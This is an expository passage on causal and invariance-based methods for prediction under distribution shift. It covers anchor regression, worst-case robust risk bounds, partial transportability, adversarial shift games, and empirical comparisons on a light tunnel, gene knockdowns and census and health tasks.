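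With $L$ categories, the method needs $L-1$ such effects, and their averages must differ enough between categories for the equations to have a unique solution. The predictor must include the other parents of these effects and may use only non-descendants of the outcome. A hidden cause of the exam result is harmless unless it also influences the offers directly.

The method reverses the requirement of invariant causal prediction, because its error comes from changes in how universities make offers. If universities in the new region gave everyone 0.6 extra offers, the estimate of $p$ would be too high by 0.2. If passing raised the average by only 0.3 offers instead of three, the error would be ten times as large. Goddard and Xiang's risk bound contains a term for this kind of change between training and test data, which the analyst cannot measure without labels.

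When the graph is unknown, their algorithm searches over pairs of effects and predictors for the pair that minimises the estimated test error plus a penalty for effects whose average residuals differ between training environments. In simulations with two categories and a large change in the outcome's equation, its accuracy averaged about 95%, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. Stabilized regression, Pfister and colleagues' method of averaging over stable sets, scored about 50% because it rarely found a set to accept. The neural-network version of the algorithm also had the highest accuracy in all three tests on data from a light tunnel, where the outcome was the brightness of a green light. The other methods did not use the unlabelled test data, so much of the gain may come from that extra information.

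### Which effects remain well specified

An analyst with data from only one environment can still look for covariates whose estimated effects are unaffected by hidden variables. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2024), in *Assessing the overall and partial causal well-specification of nonlinear additive noise models*, call a covariate's effect well specified if the covariate is independent of the outcome's hidden causes given the other covariates and its effect does not interact with those causes.

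Let pupils complete practice papers $P$ in proportion to their hours:

$$X = H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad P = X + \varepsilon_P, \qquad Y = X + P + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Among pupils with equal hours, the number of papers is unrelated to interest. Regression gives the correct coefficient of 1 for papers, but 2 instead of 1 for hours. The fitted model's risk is 3. It stays at 3 if teachers hand out $t$ more papers, but becomes $3 + t^2$ if the school adds $t$ hours. An analyst who knows which effects are well specified therefore knows which shifts will not raise the model's risk. Private tuition in the earlier example does not meet the first condition.

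The test checks whether the residual $Y - E[Y \mid X]$ is independent of a covariate given the others. If the variables are jointly normal, the residual is independent of every covariate regardless of confounding, so the test detects nothing. The paper's example would therefore need non-normal noise. If the covariates include a descendant of the outcome, none of the observed parents is well specified, except in special cases where effects cancel.

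Schultheiss and Bühlmann describe the covariates that pass their test as those for which the data do not contradict a causal interpretation. A weak test is riskier here than in invariant causal prediction, because a covariate is kept unless the test finds evidence against it.

### The cost of the search

With 13 covariates there are 8,192 subsets to test, and with 30 there are more than a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest starting with small sets and stopping once the accepted sets have no covariate in common. The analyst can also limit the size of the sets, or first select covariates with the Lasso. If the Lasso keeps all the parents with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the guarantee weakens only from $1-\alpha$ to $1-2\alpha$. But the Lasso may miss a parent, and hidden confounding makes this more likely.

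A much faster algorithm that works in every case is unlikely to exist. Yihong Gu and co-authors proved in 2025 that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, even with linear models and two environments, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of covariates. The causal Dantzig avoids this difficulty by making an assumption about how the environments differ.

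## Test shifts in directions never seen in training

If training environments differ only in hours of study, comparing the environments doesn't show the effects of other covariates. Anchor regression therefore protects only against new shifts in the same directions as the old ones. But a new school may differ in some other way, and Kostin and colleagues work out the best any predictor can do in that case.

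### What the training data leave open

Let the covariates be hours of study ($X_1$) and hours of sleep before the exam ($X_2$), with

$$X_1 = A + H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2 + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Sleep has variance 1 and is independent of the other causes. The type of school $A$ is again $+1$ or $-1$ and changes only hours of study, so comparing the two kinds of school gives the structural coefficient of 1 for study. Among pupils who study equally long, each extra hour of sleep goes with one extra mark, but the analyst cannot tell whether sleep is the reason. Calm pupils might sleep longer and also do better in exams, while sleep itself does nothing or even harm. The data fit

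$$Y = X_1 + aX_2 + \xi_a$$

for every value of $a$, as long as hidden influences that go with sleep account for the other $1-a$ marks.

If the exam starts later and everybody sleeps $t$ hours longer, the risk of a predictor with weight $b_2$ on sleep increases by $(a-b_2)^2t^2$. With a weight of 1, the increase is zero if $a=1$, $t^2$ if $a=0$ and $9t^2$ if $a=-2$.

Proposition 1 of Kostin and colleagues shows that the training environments determine the structural coefficients $\beta$ only along the directions in which the covariates have shifted. Adding any vector $\alpha$ perpendicular to those directions to $\beta$ gives another model consistent with the training environments, provided that the covariance between $\eta$ and $\xi$ changes by $-\Sigma_\eta\alpha$ and the variance of $\xi$ adjusts to match. All these models have the same worst-case risk when the test shifts stay in the seen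 directions, which is why anchor regression works without identifying $\beta$. When the test shifts include a new direction, the models' worst-case risks differ, so the training environments determine only a set that contains the true one.

A direction seen in training can combine several covariates. If pupils lose an hour of sleep for every compulsory hour of study, comparing the two kinds of school identifies only the difference between the coefficients for study and sleep.

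### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk of a predictor as its largest risk over all permitted shifts and all models that fit the training data. They call it the identifiable robust risk in the conference abstract. Without a further assumption, this risk is infinite for any new shift because $a$ could be arbitrarily large, so they assume that the vector of structural coefficients has length at most $C$.

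Theorem 3.1 then gives the worst-case robust risk of a coefficient vector $b$ as

$$\gamma'\left(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\|\right)^2 + \gamma\,(\beta^S - b)^\top M_{\text{seen}}\,(\beta^S - b) + R_0(b).$$

- $R_0(b)$ is the risk on unshifted data.
- The middle term is the cost of shifts in seen directions. $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes their shape, $\gamma$ their squared size, and $\beta^S$ is the part of $\beta$ that the training data determine.
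- The first term is the cost of shifts in new directions. The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, and $\gamma'$ limits the squared size of the shift.
- $C_{\ker} = \sqrt{C^2 - \|\beta^S\|^2}$ is the greatest possible length of the undetermined part of $\beta$.

The first term follows from the same calculation as in the example. If $\alpha$ is the undetermined part, a new shift adds at most $\gamma'\|R^\top(\alpha - b)\|^2$ to the risk. The worst $\alpha$ has length $C_{\ker}$ and points opposite to the predictor's weights, so the two lengths add.

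Suppose the analyst in the example assumes that an hour of sleep raises or lowers the mark by at most two points, so $C_{\ker} = 2$. With $\gamma = 5$, which covers timetable shifts of up to 2.24 hours, the worst-case robust risks are as follows.

| Predictor | Weights on study and sleep | No shift in sleep | Up to 0.5 hours | Up to 1 hour | Up to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 and 1 | 5.44 | 7.69 | 14.44 | 41.44 |
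| Anchor regression | 1.29 and 1 | 4.43 | 6.68 | 13.43 | 40.43 |
| Ignoring sleep | 1.29 and 0 | 5.43 | 6.43 | 9.43 | 21.43 |
| Best predictor | 1.29 and 1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 4.43 | 6.23 | 9.43 | 21.43 |

The last row lists the best weight on sleep for each column in turn.

### Abstaining in new directions

When test shifts include no new directions ($\gamma' = 0$), the best attainable risk levels off as shifts in the seen directions grow. In this example it is $5 - 4/(2+\gamma)$, which never exceeds 5, while the risk of least squares keeps growing. When shifts also occur in new directions, every method's risk grows without limit as $\gamma'$ increases. Even a predictor with no weight in those directions has a risk that rises by $C_{\ker}^2$ for each unit of $\gamma'$, because the analyst doesn't know how sleep affects marks.

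Once $\gamma'$ is large enough, the best predictor has $R^\top b = 0$, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining from prediction in the new directions. The weight reaches exactly zero because the first term of the theorem contains $2\gamma' C_{\ker}\|R^\top b\|$, which penalizes the length of the weight vector rather than its squared length. The Lasso sets coefficients to zero for the same reason. In the example, the best weight on sleep is $(1-2\gamma')/(1+\gamma')$ for $\gamma'$ up to 0.5, which corresponds to a shift of 0.71 hours, and zero for larger $\gamma'$.

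The theorem's threshold is sufficient but not exact. It equals $(\kappa+1)/C_{\ker}$ times the length, along the new directions, of the covariance between the covariates and $Y - \beta^{S\top}X$ on unshifted data. Here $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\eta$. In the example, the theorem's threshold is 1.5, three times the exact one.

A predictor that abstains can still use some covariates whose coefficients are undetermined. For example, if a pupil's age never varied between schools and cannot shift in the new setting, the best predictor can use it, whatever the reason for its association with marks.

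### Anchor regression and least squares in new directions

Any fixed predictor's worst-case robust risk rises with $\gamma'$ at the rate $(C_{\ker} + \|R^\top b\|)^2$. Corollary 3.2 applies this formula to anchor regression and least squares. Both rates exceed the abstaining predictor's $C_{\ker}^2$ unless the method puts no weight in the new directions. In the example, both rates are 9, compared with 4 for the abstaining predictor. Anchor regression is still optimal in the limit of very small new shifts, and in the example it does better than ignoring sleep up to a shift of 0.45 hours.

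Under the corollary, anchor regression can have a higher worst-case robust risk than least squares. In the earlier example, private tuition raises both study and marks, and the timetable shifts study alone. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ has a weight of 0.71 on tuition, while least squares has a weight of 0.33. If $C_{\ker}$ is again 2 and a new school changes tuition without changing hours of study, the rates are 7.37 for anchor regression and 5.44 for least squares. Least squares then has the lower worst-case robust risk once the change in tuition exceeds 0.73 hours. Anchor regression puts less weight on study than least squares does, and as a result puts more on tuition, whose effect the training data do not determine.

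### Choosing the bound C

The user must choose $C$ in advance so that it very probably exceeds the length of the true coefficient vector. The data can rule out only values below $\|\beta^S\|$. In the gene-expression test in the next section, Kostin and colleagues set $C_{\ker}$ to 1.

The choice of $C_{\ker}$ affects the predictor as well as the reported risk. With $C_{\ker} = 0.5$, the analyst in the example would use sleep until its shift reached 1.41 hours, but with $C_{\ker} = 10$ only until it reached 0.32 hours. Subject knowledge is the natural basis for a limit. Without it, a user could assume that the unknown effect is no larger than the known effect of a comparable covariate, much as Cinelli and Hazlett do for omitted variables. The covariates first need a common scale, because otherwise the length of the coefficient vector depends on whether sleep is measured in hours or minutes.

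A bound on length also treats positive and negative effects as equally plausible. The next table shows the risk for different true effects of sleep when sleep may shift by up to $t$ hours and the timetable by up to 2.24.

| True effect of an hour's sleep | Anchor regression | Ignoring sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.43 + t^2$ | $5.43 + 4t^2$ |
| 1 | 4.43 | $5.43 + t^2$ |
| 0 | $4.43 + t^2$ | 5.43 |
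| −2 | $4.43 + 9t^2$ | $5.43 + 4t^2$ |

Ignoring sleep reduces the risk only if its true effect is below one half and the shift is large enough. If an analyst can rule out that sleep lowers marks, so that the effect lies between 0 and 2, they should keep the weight of 1 however large the shift. The worst-case risk is then $4.43 + t^2$. Abstaining is therefore right when the sign of an effect is unknown, but users often know the sign.

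### Estimating the predictor

To compute the predictor, Kostin and colleagues first estimate the seen directions from differences in means and covariances between the training environments and an unshifted reference environment. They then obtain $\beta^S$ from anchor regression or DRIG with a very large penalty, and minimise the formula in Theorem 3.1. If no environment is unshifted, the user can choose one as the reference and measure all shifts relative to it. The computed predictor converges to the best predictor if the estimates of the directions and of $\beta^S$ converge.

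Seen and unseen directions are hard to tell apart in a finite sample. Environments always differ a little in every direction by chance, so the user has to decide which differences are real. A direction with a real but tiny shift counts as seen, but the user learns very little from it. In the earlier weak-instrument calculation, the standard error of the slope was about 2.2 with 100 pupils, so a prior limit of 2 would have been more informative than the estimate.

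Kostin and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 15 covariates and six training shifts. When the test shifts stayed in directions seen in training, the risks of anchor regression and the new method levelled off, while that of least squares kept rising. When the test shifts included two new directions, all three risks rose linearly, but the new method's rose much more slowly and stayed close to the theoretical minimum. The simulations used the least favourable coefficients that fitted the training data and gave the new method the true $\gamma'$, so they confirm the formula but don't show that the method has an advantage in typical cases.

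### Partial transportability

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a concurrent framework that covers categorical variables and does not assume linear equations. It starts from a causal graph in which the user marks the variables whose equations may differ between each training domain and the target. The method then searches for the largest expected loss over all models that agree with the graph and the training data.

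This search is finite because a categorical variable can depend on its parents in only finitely many ways. If $X$ and $Y$ are binary and $X$ is the only observed parent of $Y$, then $Y$ is always 0, always 1, equal to $X$ or the opposite of $X$. Hidden causes determine which of these four rules applies to each individual. A model is a table of eight probabilities, one for each combination of a value of $X$ and a rule for $Y$. Domains that share an equation must have the same probabilities for its rules. In this case, the largest error rate can be found by solving a linear program. By Theorem 1, the general version of the bound is tight.

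For larger problems, the Neural-TR algorithm replaces the tables with neural networks that share parameters wherever the domains share an equation. A second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, uses Neural-TR to train a classifier. It finds the worst target distribution for the current classifier, generates data from that distribution, retrains the classifier to do well on all the data generated so far, and repeats.

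In one example, the outcome depends on ten binary causes and a hidden variable. One covariate, $W$, records the hidden variable almost perfectly in training. Another, $Z$, copies the outcome 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise, and this rule never changes. A classifier based on the causes and $W$ has error rates of 1% and 4% in the two training domains, but Neural-TR found a compatible target domain where its error rate is 90%. A classifier based on the causes alone has an error rate of 20% in every domain. Causal Robust Optimization selected $Z$ alone, with a reported worst-case error rate of 5%.

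That figure appears too low. If $W$ always differed from the outcome in the target, which the stated assumptions allow, $Z$ would be wrong 10% of the time. This doesn't change the ranking of the classifiers, but it shows that a numerical search can miss the worst case even though the theorem guarantees a valid bound at the exact optimum.

The framework of Jalaldoust and colleagues requires the graph but no limit on the size of the shifts. It also needs no counterpart to $C$, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Kostin and colleagues' framework doesn't require the graph, but it assumes linearity and limits on both the shifts and the coefficients.

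### Related work from 2025 and 2026

*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) finds a similar limit for a different task, predicting the whole distribution of the data after a new perturbation. Its Theorem 4.7 shows that the training data determine this distribution if the new perturbation, measured relative to a reference, is a linear combination of those in training. For example, data on a longer timetable and on a later exam could determine the effect of both changes together. The proof requires the shift in the latent variables to be linear in the perturbation. Kostin and colleagues expect that their own results can also be extended to shifts in a latent space.

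Another approach tries to do without training shifts. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) reweights a single observational data set according to the model's predictions to create artificial environments, then looks for a function whose squared error is the same in all of them. This identifies the causal function under an additional orthogonality condition. But the method assumes that the noise is independent of the causal prediction. Hidden confounding violates this assumption, so reweighting cannot replace the missing variation in the school example.

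## Experiments with known interventions

When researchers make a change themselves, they can trace a rise in prediction error to the equation they altered. In a simulation they know every equation, and in a laboratory device they know much of the physics, but in living cells they often know little more than which gene they suppressed.

### An adversary in a simulated system

Kühne and colleagues simulated their game between a leader, who publishes a predictor, and a follower, who then intervenes. The outcome has two parents, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two children, $X_3$ and $X_4$. In the linear version,

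$$X_1 = 1.1X_2 + 0.3\varepsilon_1 + \delta_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + 0.8X_2 + 0.4\varepsilon_Y,$$

$$X_3 = 1.2Y + 0.5\varepsilon_3, \qquad X_4 = 1.4Y + 0.55X_2 + 0.2\varepsilon_4 + \delta_4, \qquad X_5 = 1.3X_4 + 0.2\varepsilon_5.$$

All noise terms have variance 1, as does $X_2$. The follower controls $\delta_1$ and $\delta_4$, each of which must lie between $-b$ and $b$. Neural networks compute each shift from the other inputs of its equation, including the noise, so the follower can choose a different shift for every observation. The stable blanket is $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$.

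The leader uses the exact regression functions, so sampling error plays no role. If the follower makes the error as large as possible, the equations imply these mean squared errors:

| Covariates used | $b = 0$ | $b = 0.25$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Stable blanket | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| All five | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.153 | 0.455 |

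The simulated curves have the same shape. Using all five covariates is best up to a bound of about 0.31, but from about 0.52 it is worse than using the parents alone. Even 0.52 is less than a sixth of the standard deviation of $X_4$ in training. Such small shifts do so much harm because $X_4$ tracks the outcome very closely in training, so the regression gives it a large weight.

The theory already implies these results, so the linear simulation mainly checks the algebra. The nonlinear version adds estimation error, because the leader fits neural networks to 50,000 observations. The ranking stayed the same, but the errors for the parents and the stable blanket rose slightly with the bound. For the parents, the rise between $b = 0.25$ and $b = 1$ came entirely from the follower moving observations to regions where the fitted function was less accurate.

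About 80% of the rise for the stable blanket had a different cause. The follower lowered $X_1$ for most observations, which moved the outcome to values at which $X_3$ was less informative. In this version the average of $X_3$ given the outcome is $\tanh(1.2Y) + 0.45Y^2$. This curve is flat near $Y = -0.7$, so small differences in the outcome there barely change the average of $X_3$. An untouched child can thus become less useful for prediction even though its equation stays the same. The stable blanket still had a lower error than the parents at every bound.

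With larger training samples, the curves for the parents and the stable blanket became flatter, while the predictor with all five covariates remained unstable. The ranking also stayed the same when the follower aimed for low predictions instead of large errors.

### Errors inserted into the parent set

The best-performing method in these simulations was given the correct graph. The linear equations also show exactly how much using a wrong parent set increases the error. The next table shows the mean squared error when one variable shifts by 1 for every observation.

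| Covariates used | No shift | $X_1$ shifts by 1 | $X_4$ shifts by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ (correct) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| $X_1$ only | 0.204 | 0.663 | 0.204 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.250 | 1.250 | 0.250 |
| $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.419 |

Validation on unshifted data would show the added error from a missing parent, but it would favour the set with $X_4$, because that set's error is about a ninth of the correct set's. Which mistake is worse after a shift depends on how the shift is measured. Leaving out $X_1$ raises the error most per unit of shift. But $X_4$ has a standard deviation of 3.3 in training, compared with 1.1 for $X_1$. If each variable shifts by one standard deviation, the error is 1.55 without $X_1$ and 4.37 with $X_4$.

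*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing interventions in a system with a known graph, argues for a ranking of parent-set errors but does not measure their effects. It argues that an extra parent is nearly harmless because the fitted model gives it almost no weight, and that a missing parent sets a lower bound on the loss. In this ranking, a reversed edge, which makes an effect look like a cause, is the most damaging error because no choice of interventions can repair it.

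The claim about extra parents holds only if there is no hidden confounder. In a version of the earlier private tuition example where tuition had no direct effect on marks, it still had a coefficient of −1. This bias does not depend on how much tuition varies.

*Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) reports an experiment on finding the best intervention when random graphs of five variables have missing, extra or reversed edges. Missing and reversed edges introduced errors that the method could not undo, but extra edges did not. This result agrees with the argument in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, although the experiment did not measure prediction error.

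Other studies found only moderate harm from wrong edges. In the simulations of *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models* (2022), an algorithm repeatedly chose interventions using a graph with a few wrong edges. After 5,000 rounds, its regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best intervention, was only slightly higher than with the correct graph. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) added one to three false edges to a graph used to explain prediction errors and concluded that the method might still find the true causes.

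*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) shows why an extra edge may only make an analysis more cautious. The true model has two valid instruments, and the false edges run from the instruments to the outcome. The range of possible causal effects was 0.01 to 0.41 with the correct graph, −0.23 to 0.59 with one false edge, and −0.35 to 0.67 with two. The wider ranges still contain the range from the correct graph, because the false edges only lead the analyst to discard valid instruments. Overlooking a real edge from an instrument to the outcome is more dangerous, as in the earlier case of schools with longer hours and better teachers.

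### A light tunnel with an incomplete graph

Kühne and colleagues also played their game on a physical device, a light tunnel built by Juan Gamella and co-authors. A lamp with red, green and blue settings shines down the tunnel, and pairs of infrared and visible-light sensors measure the light at three positions. Two polarizing filters affect only the third pair, which also has a small infrared LED above it.

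The outcome is 1 if the infrared reading at the first position exceeds 12,500 and 0 otherwise. The seven covariates are the three lamp settings and the readings of the second and third sensor pairs. After measuring the outcome, the experimenters used it to set the LED and one filter, then took new readings. The third pair's readings are therefore descendants of the outcome. In training, the third pair's infrared reading was a very good predictor.

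The experimenters prepared 49 environments with different LED and filter settings, some of which reverse the training relation. The follower chose the environment with the lowest average prediction from those closest to a reference environment, and the bound set how many it could choose from. The reported results cover choices among the closest 1, 2, 5, 12 and 24. The 24 closest include only the weakest reversals, so the experiment probably understates the harm that a freer follower could do to a model that uses the third pair.

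#### Two graphs and two stable blankets

Gamella and co-authors published a partial causal graph for the device and warn that a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect or a hidden confounder. An analyst who ignored the warning would conclude that sensors at different positions carry no information about each other once the lamp settings are known. The stable blanket would then be only the three lamp settings, {RGB}.

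Tests on the training data rejected this independence at the 1% level in most training environments. Kühne and colleagues suspect that the explanation is background light, which would be a hidden common cause of all the sensors. A lamp whose output differs slightly from its settings would also be a hidden common cause. With such a confounder in the graph, the stable blanket also includes the second sensor pair, so it becomes {RGB, ir_2, vis_2}.

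The leader fitted random forests to several sets of covariates, using 10,000 observations from each of three training environments. The ranking of the errors is clear from the plot by Kühne and colleagues, although they don't list the values.

| Predictor | Error in the reference environment | Error after the follower's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp settings | Higher than with the second pair added | Higher than with the second pair added |
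| Lamp settings and second pair | Lower than with lamp settings alone | Tied for lowest with five or more environments |
| All seven covariates | Lower than with lamp settings alone | Highest when the follower had many environments |

The gap between the first two rows directly measures how much the wrong graph worsened prediction. The graph lacked a confounder, which led the analyst to leave out useful covariates that nobody could manipulate. The lamp settings alone gave a less accurate predictor, but the follower still could not shift its average prediction much. The follower could strongly influence only the predictor with all seven covariates. An analyst who overlooked the interventions on the third pair would have chosen that predictor.

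Stabilized classification, a version of stabilized regression for binary outcomes, did not need a graph. It tested all 128 subsets of the covariates, and only the subset consisting of the lamp settings and the second pair passed the tests for both invariance and sufficient predictive accuracy. Its error matched that of the forest fitted to the same covariates.

This success depended on training environments that varied the same LED and filter the follower later used, so the data could show that the third pair was unstable. If the follower had been able to tamper with the second pair, which nobody disturbed in training, the training data would not have shown the risk.

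### Gene knockdowns

Kostin and colleagues compared five methods on data from 162,751 human cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time. They took 28 genes that were always active in unperturbed cells and predicted the activity of each from the three genes most strongly correlated with it.

Each training set combined 10,691 unperturbed cells with 20 cells in which one of the three covariates had been knocked down. Knockdowns of the other two covariates, which were absent from training, supplied 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the test cells, and the training knockdown supplied the rest. With 28 target genes and three possible training knockdowns, there were 84 training sets.

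| Share from unseen directions | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG had the lowest errors |
| 33%, 67% and 100% | The worst-case robust estimator did best, and least squares did better than anchor regression and DRIG |

The worst-case robust estimator's advantage over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of unseen directions. The estimator's error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance-based methods rose. Invariant causal prediction did not have the lowest error in any of the four mixtures. The reversal between anchor regression and least squares fits the theory for new directions, although the theory concerns the largest error and the experiment averages over all 84 training sets.

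The tuning makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret. Anchor regression, DRIG and the worst-case robust estimator all used $\gamma = 50$, but $\gamma$ means something different in each. The 20 perturbed cells make up only 0.19% of the training data, so if anchor regression weights environments by their size, as in the paper's formulas, a penalty of 50 covers shifts up to about 30% of the knockdown's average effect. The worst-case robust estimator used the identity matrix for the possible shifts, so its protection did not depend on the number of perturbed cells.

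With such a large penalty and $C_{\ker} = 1$, the estimator probably gave the unseen directions very little weight. The experiments did not include ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients, so part of the gain may come from smaller coefficients in general rather than from distinguishing seen from unseen directions.

The measure of shift strength also has a problem. To create weak shifts, Kostin and colleagues kept the perturbed cells in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to its unperturbed average. This differs from a weaker intervention because selecting cells this way can change the distribution of hidden influences, which the theory holds fixed. For example, if a school cut every pupil's study hours and an analyst kept only the pupils whose hours were still close to the old average, those pupils would probably be unusually interested in the subject.

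The experimenters knew which gene they had suppressed, but not whether the three covariates were causes of the target, effects of it, or genes that shared a regulator with it. The study therefore compares the methods under real interventions but does not measure how much of any method's error came from a wrong parent set. The small number of covariates is another limitation. A single knockdown that shifts the averages of three covariates in one direction gives no data on shifts in the other two independent directions, and with thirty covariates there would be twenty-nine such directions.

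## Evidence from natural distribution shifts

When data come from a different state or hospital, researchers don't know which equations have changed, so they can't trace an error to its source as they could in the light tunnel. But they can measure how well predictors perform under shifts that occur in practice.

### Sixteen tasks, each with a new domain

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares causal predictors with predictors that use every available feature. Its 16 classification tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, Nastl and Hardt trained models on one part of the population and tested them on another.

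They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner.

- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, plus features whose influence is plausible but uncertain or may run both ways.
- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

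For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change their habits. High blood pressure and heart disease are anticausal. The causal set probably lacks some parents, and the arguably causal set may contain effects of diabetes.

| Outcome | Training domain | New domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
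|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | Eight US census divisions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | High-school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other races | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hypertension | Normal weight or under | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Voting | Rest of the US | South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

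The models included boosted trees, neural networks and several methods designed for robustness. Nastl and Hardt tuned each method using only held-out data from the training domain.

### Accuracy with causal features and with all features

Allowing for sampling error, the predictors using all features had the highest accuracy in both domains in all 16 tasks. Predictors using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using the smaller causal set in every task.

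The size of the advantage varied a lot. In the income task, accuracy in New England ranged from roughly 60% to 80%, depending on the features. In the diabetes task, accuracy in the new domain varied by only about one percentage point. For unemployment, every set of features was about 97% accurate in the training domain and 95% to 96% accurate in the new one, because few people are unemployed and a constant prediction is usually right.

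Models using causal features had a smaller drop in accuracy between domains than models using all features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital. The causal model achieved this by predicting the more common outcome for everybody. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features. In 15 tasks, the drops with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

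I would give the drop in accuracy less weight than the accuracy itself, because the drop can change for reasons unrelated to stability. In seven tasks the causal predictor did little more than predict the majority class, so its drop mostly reflects how common that class is in each domain. In the income task, a constant prediction loses 7.7 points because high incomes are more common in New England.

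Accuracy can also fall when the causal mechanism is stable. Suppose that 90% of pupils with long hours pass an exam and 60% of those with short hours do. The most accurate prediction is that everybody passes. If the share with long hours falls from 80% to 20%, accuracy falls from 84% to 66%, although hours affect the result as before.

### Misclassified features and effects of the outcome

Nastl and Hardt may have put some features in the wrong group, so they repeated the comparison with one feature removed from the causal set, and with one added to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, no model trained on a reduced set was significantly more accurate in the new domain than the model trained on all features.

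The exception was the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly in an online learning tool. Removing the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, from the predictors improved accuracy in new schools. The skill is clearly a cause of success, and its distribution differs strongly between schools. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. The models may have had too little data on skills that were rare in training, in which case the error would lie in the fitted functional form rather than in the causal relationship.

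In the five tasks with anticausal features, these features alone predicted no better than a constant in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five. This is consistent with the theory of the stable blanket, in which a child of the outcome remains useful if its own equation does not change. In the unemployment task, for example, the anticausal features record how much a person has worked recently, which probably depends on unemployment in much the same way at every level of education.

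### Causal discovery and invariance methods

Nastl and Hardt also let algorithms choose the features. They could run invariant causal prediction on six tasks. In four it rejected every set of features, and for voting it found no causal predictors. For unemployment it returned a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week. Nastl and Hardt don't classify either feature as a cause, and they classify the second as an effect. As described earlier, this can happen when a test rejects the true parents but accepts a near-copy of the outcome.

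Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer parts of a causal graph from conditional independences. PC found parents in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt consider it an effect. No algorithm chose a set that gave better predictions than the arguably causal features.

Five other methods look for a representation or predictor that is invariant across training domains. The best known is invariant risk minimization, which seeks a representation of the features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, none of the five did better than a standard model trained on the arguably causal features.

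### Possible explanations

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory, but they conclude that data of this kind are unlikely to meet its assumptions. Any of several assumptions could have failed.

The shifts may have been too mild for causal features to do better. In the earlier calculations, a biased predictor had lower risk than the structural one until the shift passed a threshold. The gains from anticausal features suggest that the equations for those features did not change enough to make them harmful. Nastl and Hardt's simulations also support this explanation. Causal features did better than the full set only when the shift was strong and confined to the effects of the outcome. But the real data include only one new domain per task, so they cannot show how large a shift would reverse the ranking.

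The causal sets may also lack important causes. Nastl and Hardt removed features with no clear causal link one at a time. Removing several of them reduced accuracy in the new domain, including the hospital in a sepsis task and the state of residence for hypertension. They suggest that these features contain information about the mix of patients or socio-economic conditions. Removing a stand-in for a missing cause would have this effect. Hidden confounding would produce the same pattern, since a missing cause that also influences an observed feature is a hidden confounder. The study therefore can't separate the two explanations.

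The outcome's own mechanism may have changed. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. In some of their tasks, the variable that defines the domains is a likely cause of the outcome. For example, the hypertension models were trained on people who were not overweight and tested on people who were, and Nastl and Hardt list obesity among the likely influences on hypertension. Choosing different predictors from the other features cannot block that direct influence.

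The rejections by invariant causal prediction are weak evidence that no set of observed variables was invariant even across the training domains. The test on the income task used 121,154 observations, enough for small errors in the fitted model to cause a rejection. A rejection also does not show whether a missing cause, a hidden confounder or a changed mechanism is responsible.

An analyst could also fit the same causal features to labelled data from the new domain, to test whether the transferred model does poorly because it lacks information or because the relation it learned has changed. If refitting barely improved accuracy, the learned relation would still be about right, and missing information would explain the model's weakness. A large improvement would mean that the relation had changed, though the analyst still wouldn't know whether a hidden confounder had shifted or the mechanism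 itself had changed. Nastl and Hardt set aside a tenth of each new domain's data for later analysis and did not use it in their experiments.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. If the domains are reweighted versions of each other, and the weights depend only on the features, the classifier that is best in one domain is best in all. All features together are then an invariant set, and dropping any of them cannot improve accuracy. If the weights also depended on the outcome, the best prediction could change between domains.

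### Anchor regression in intensive care

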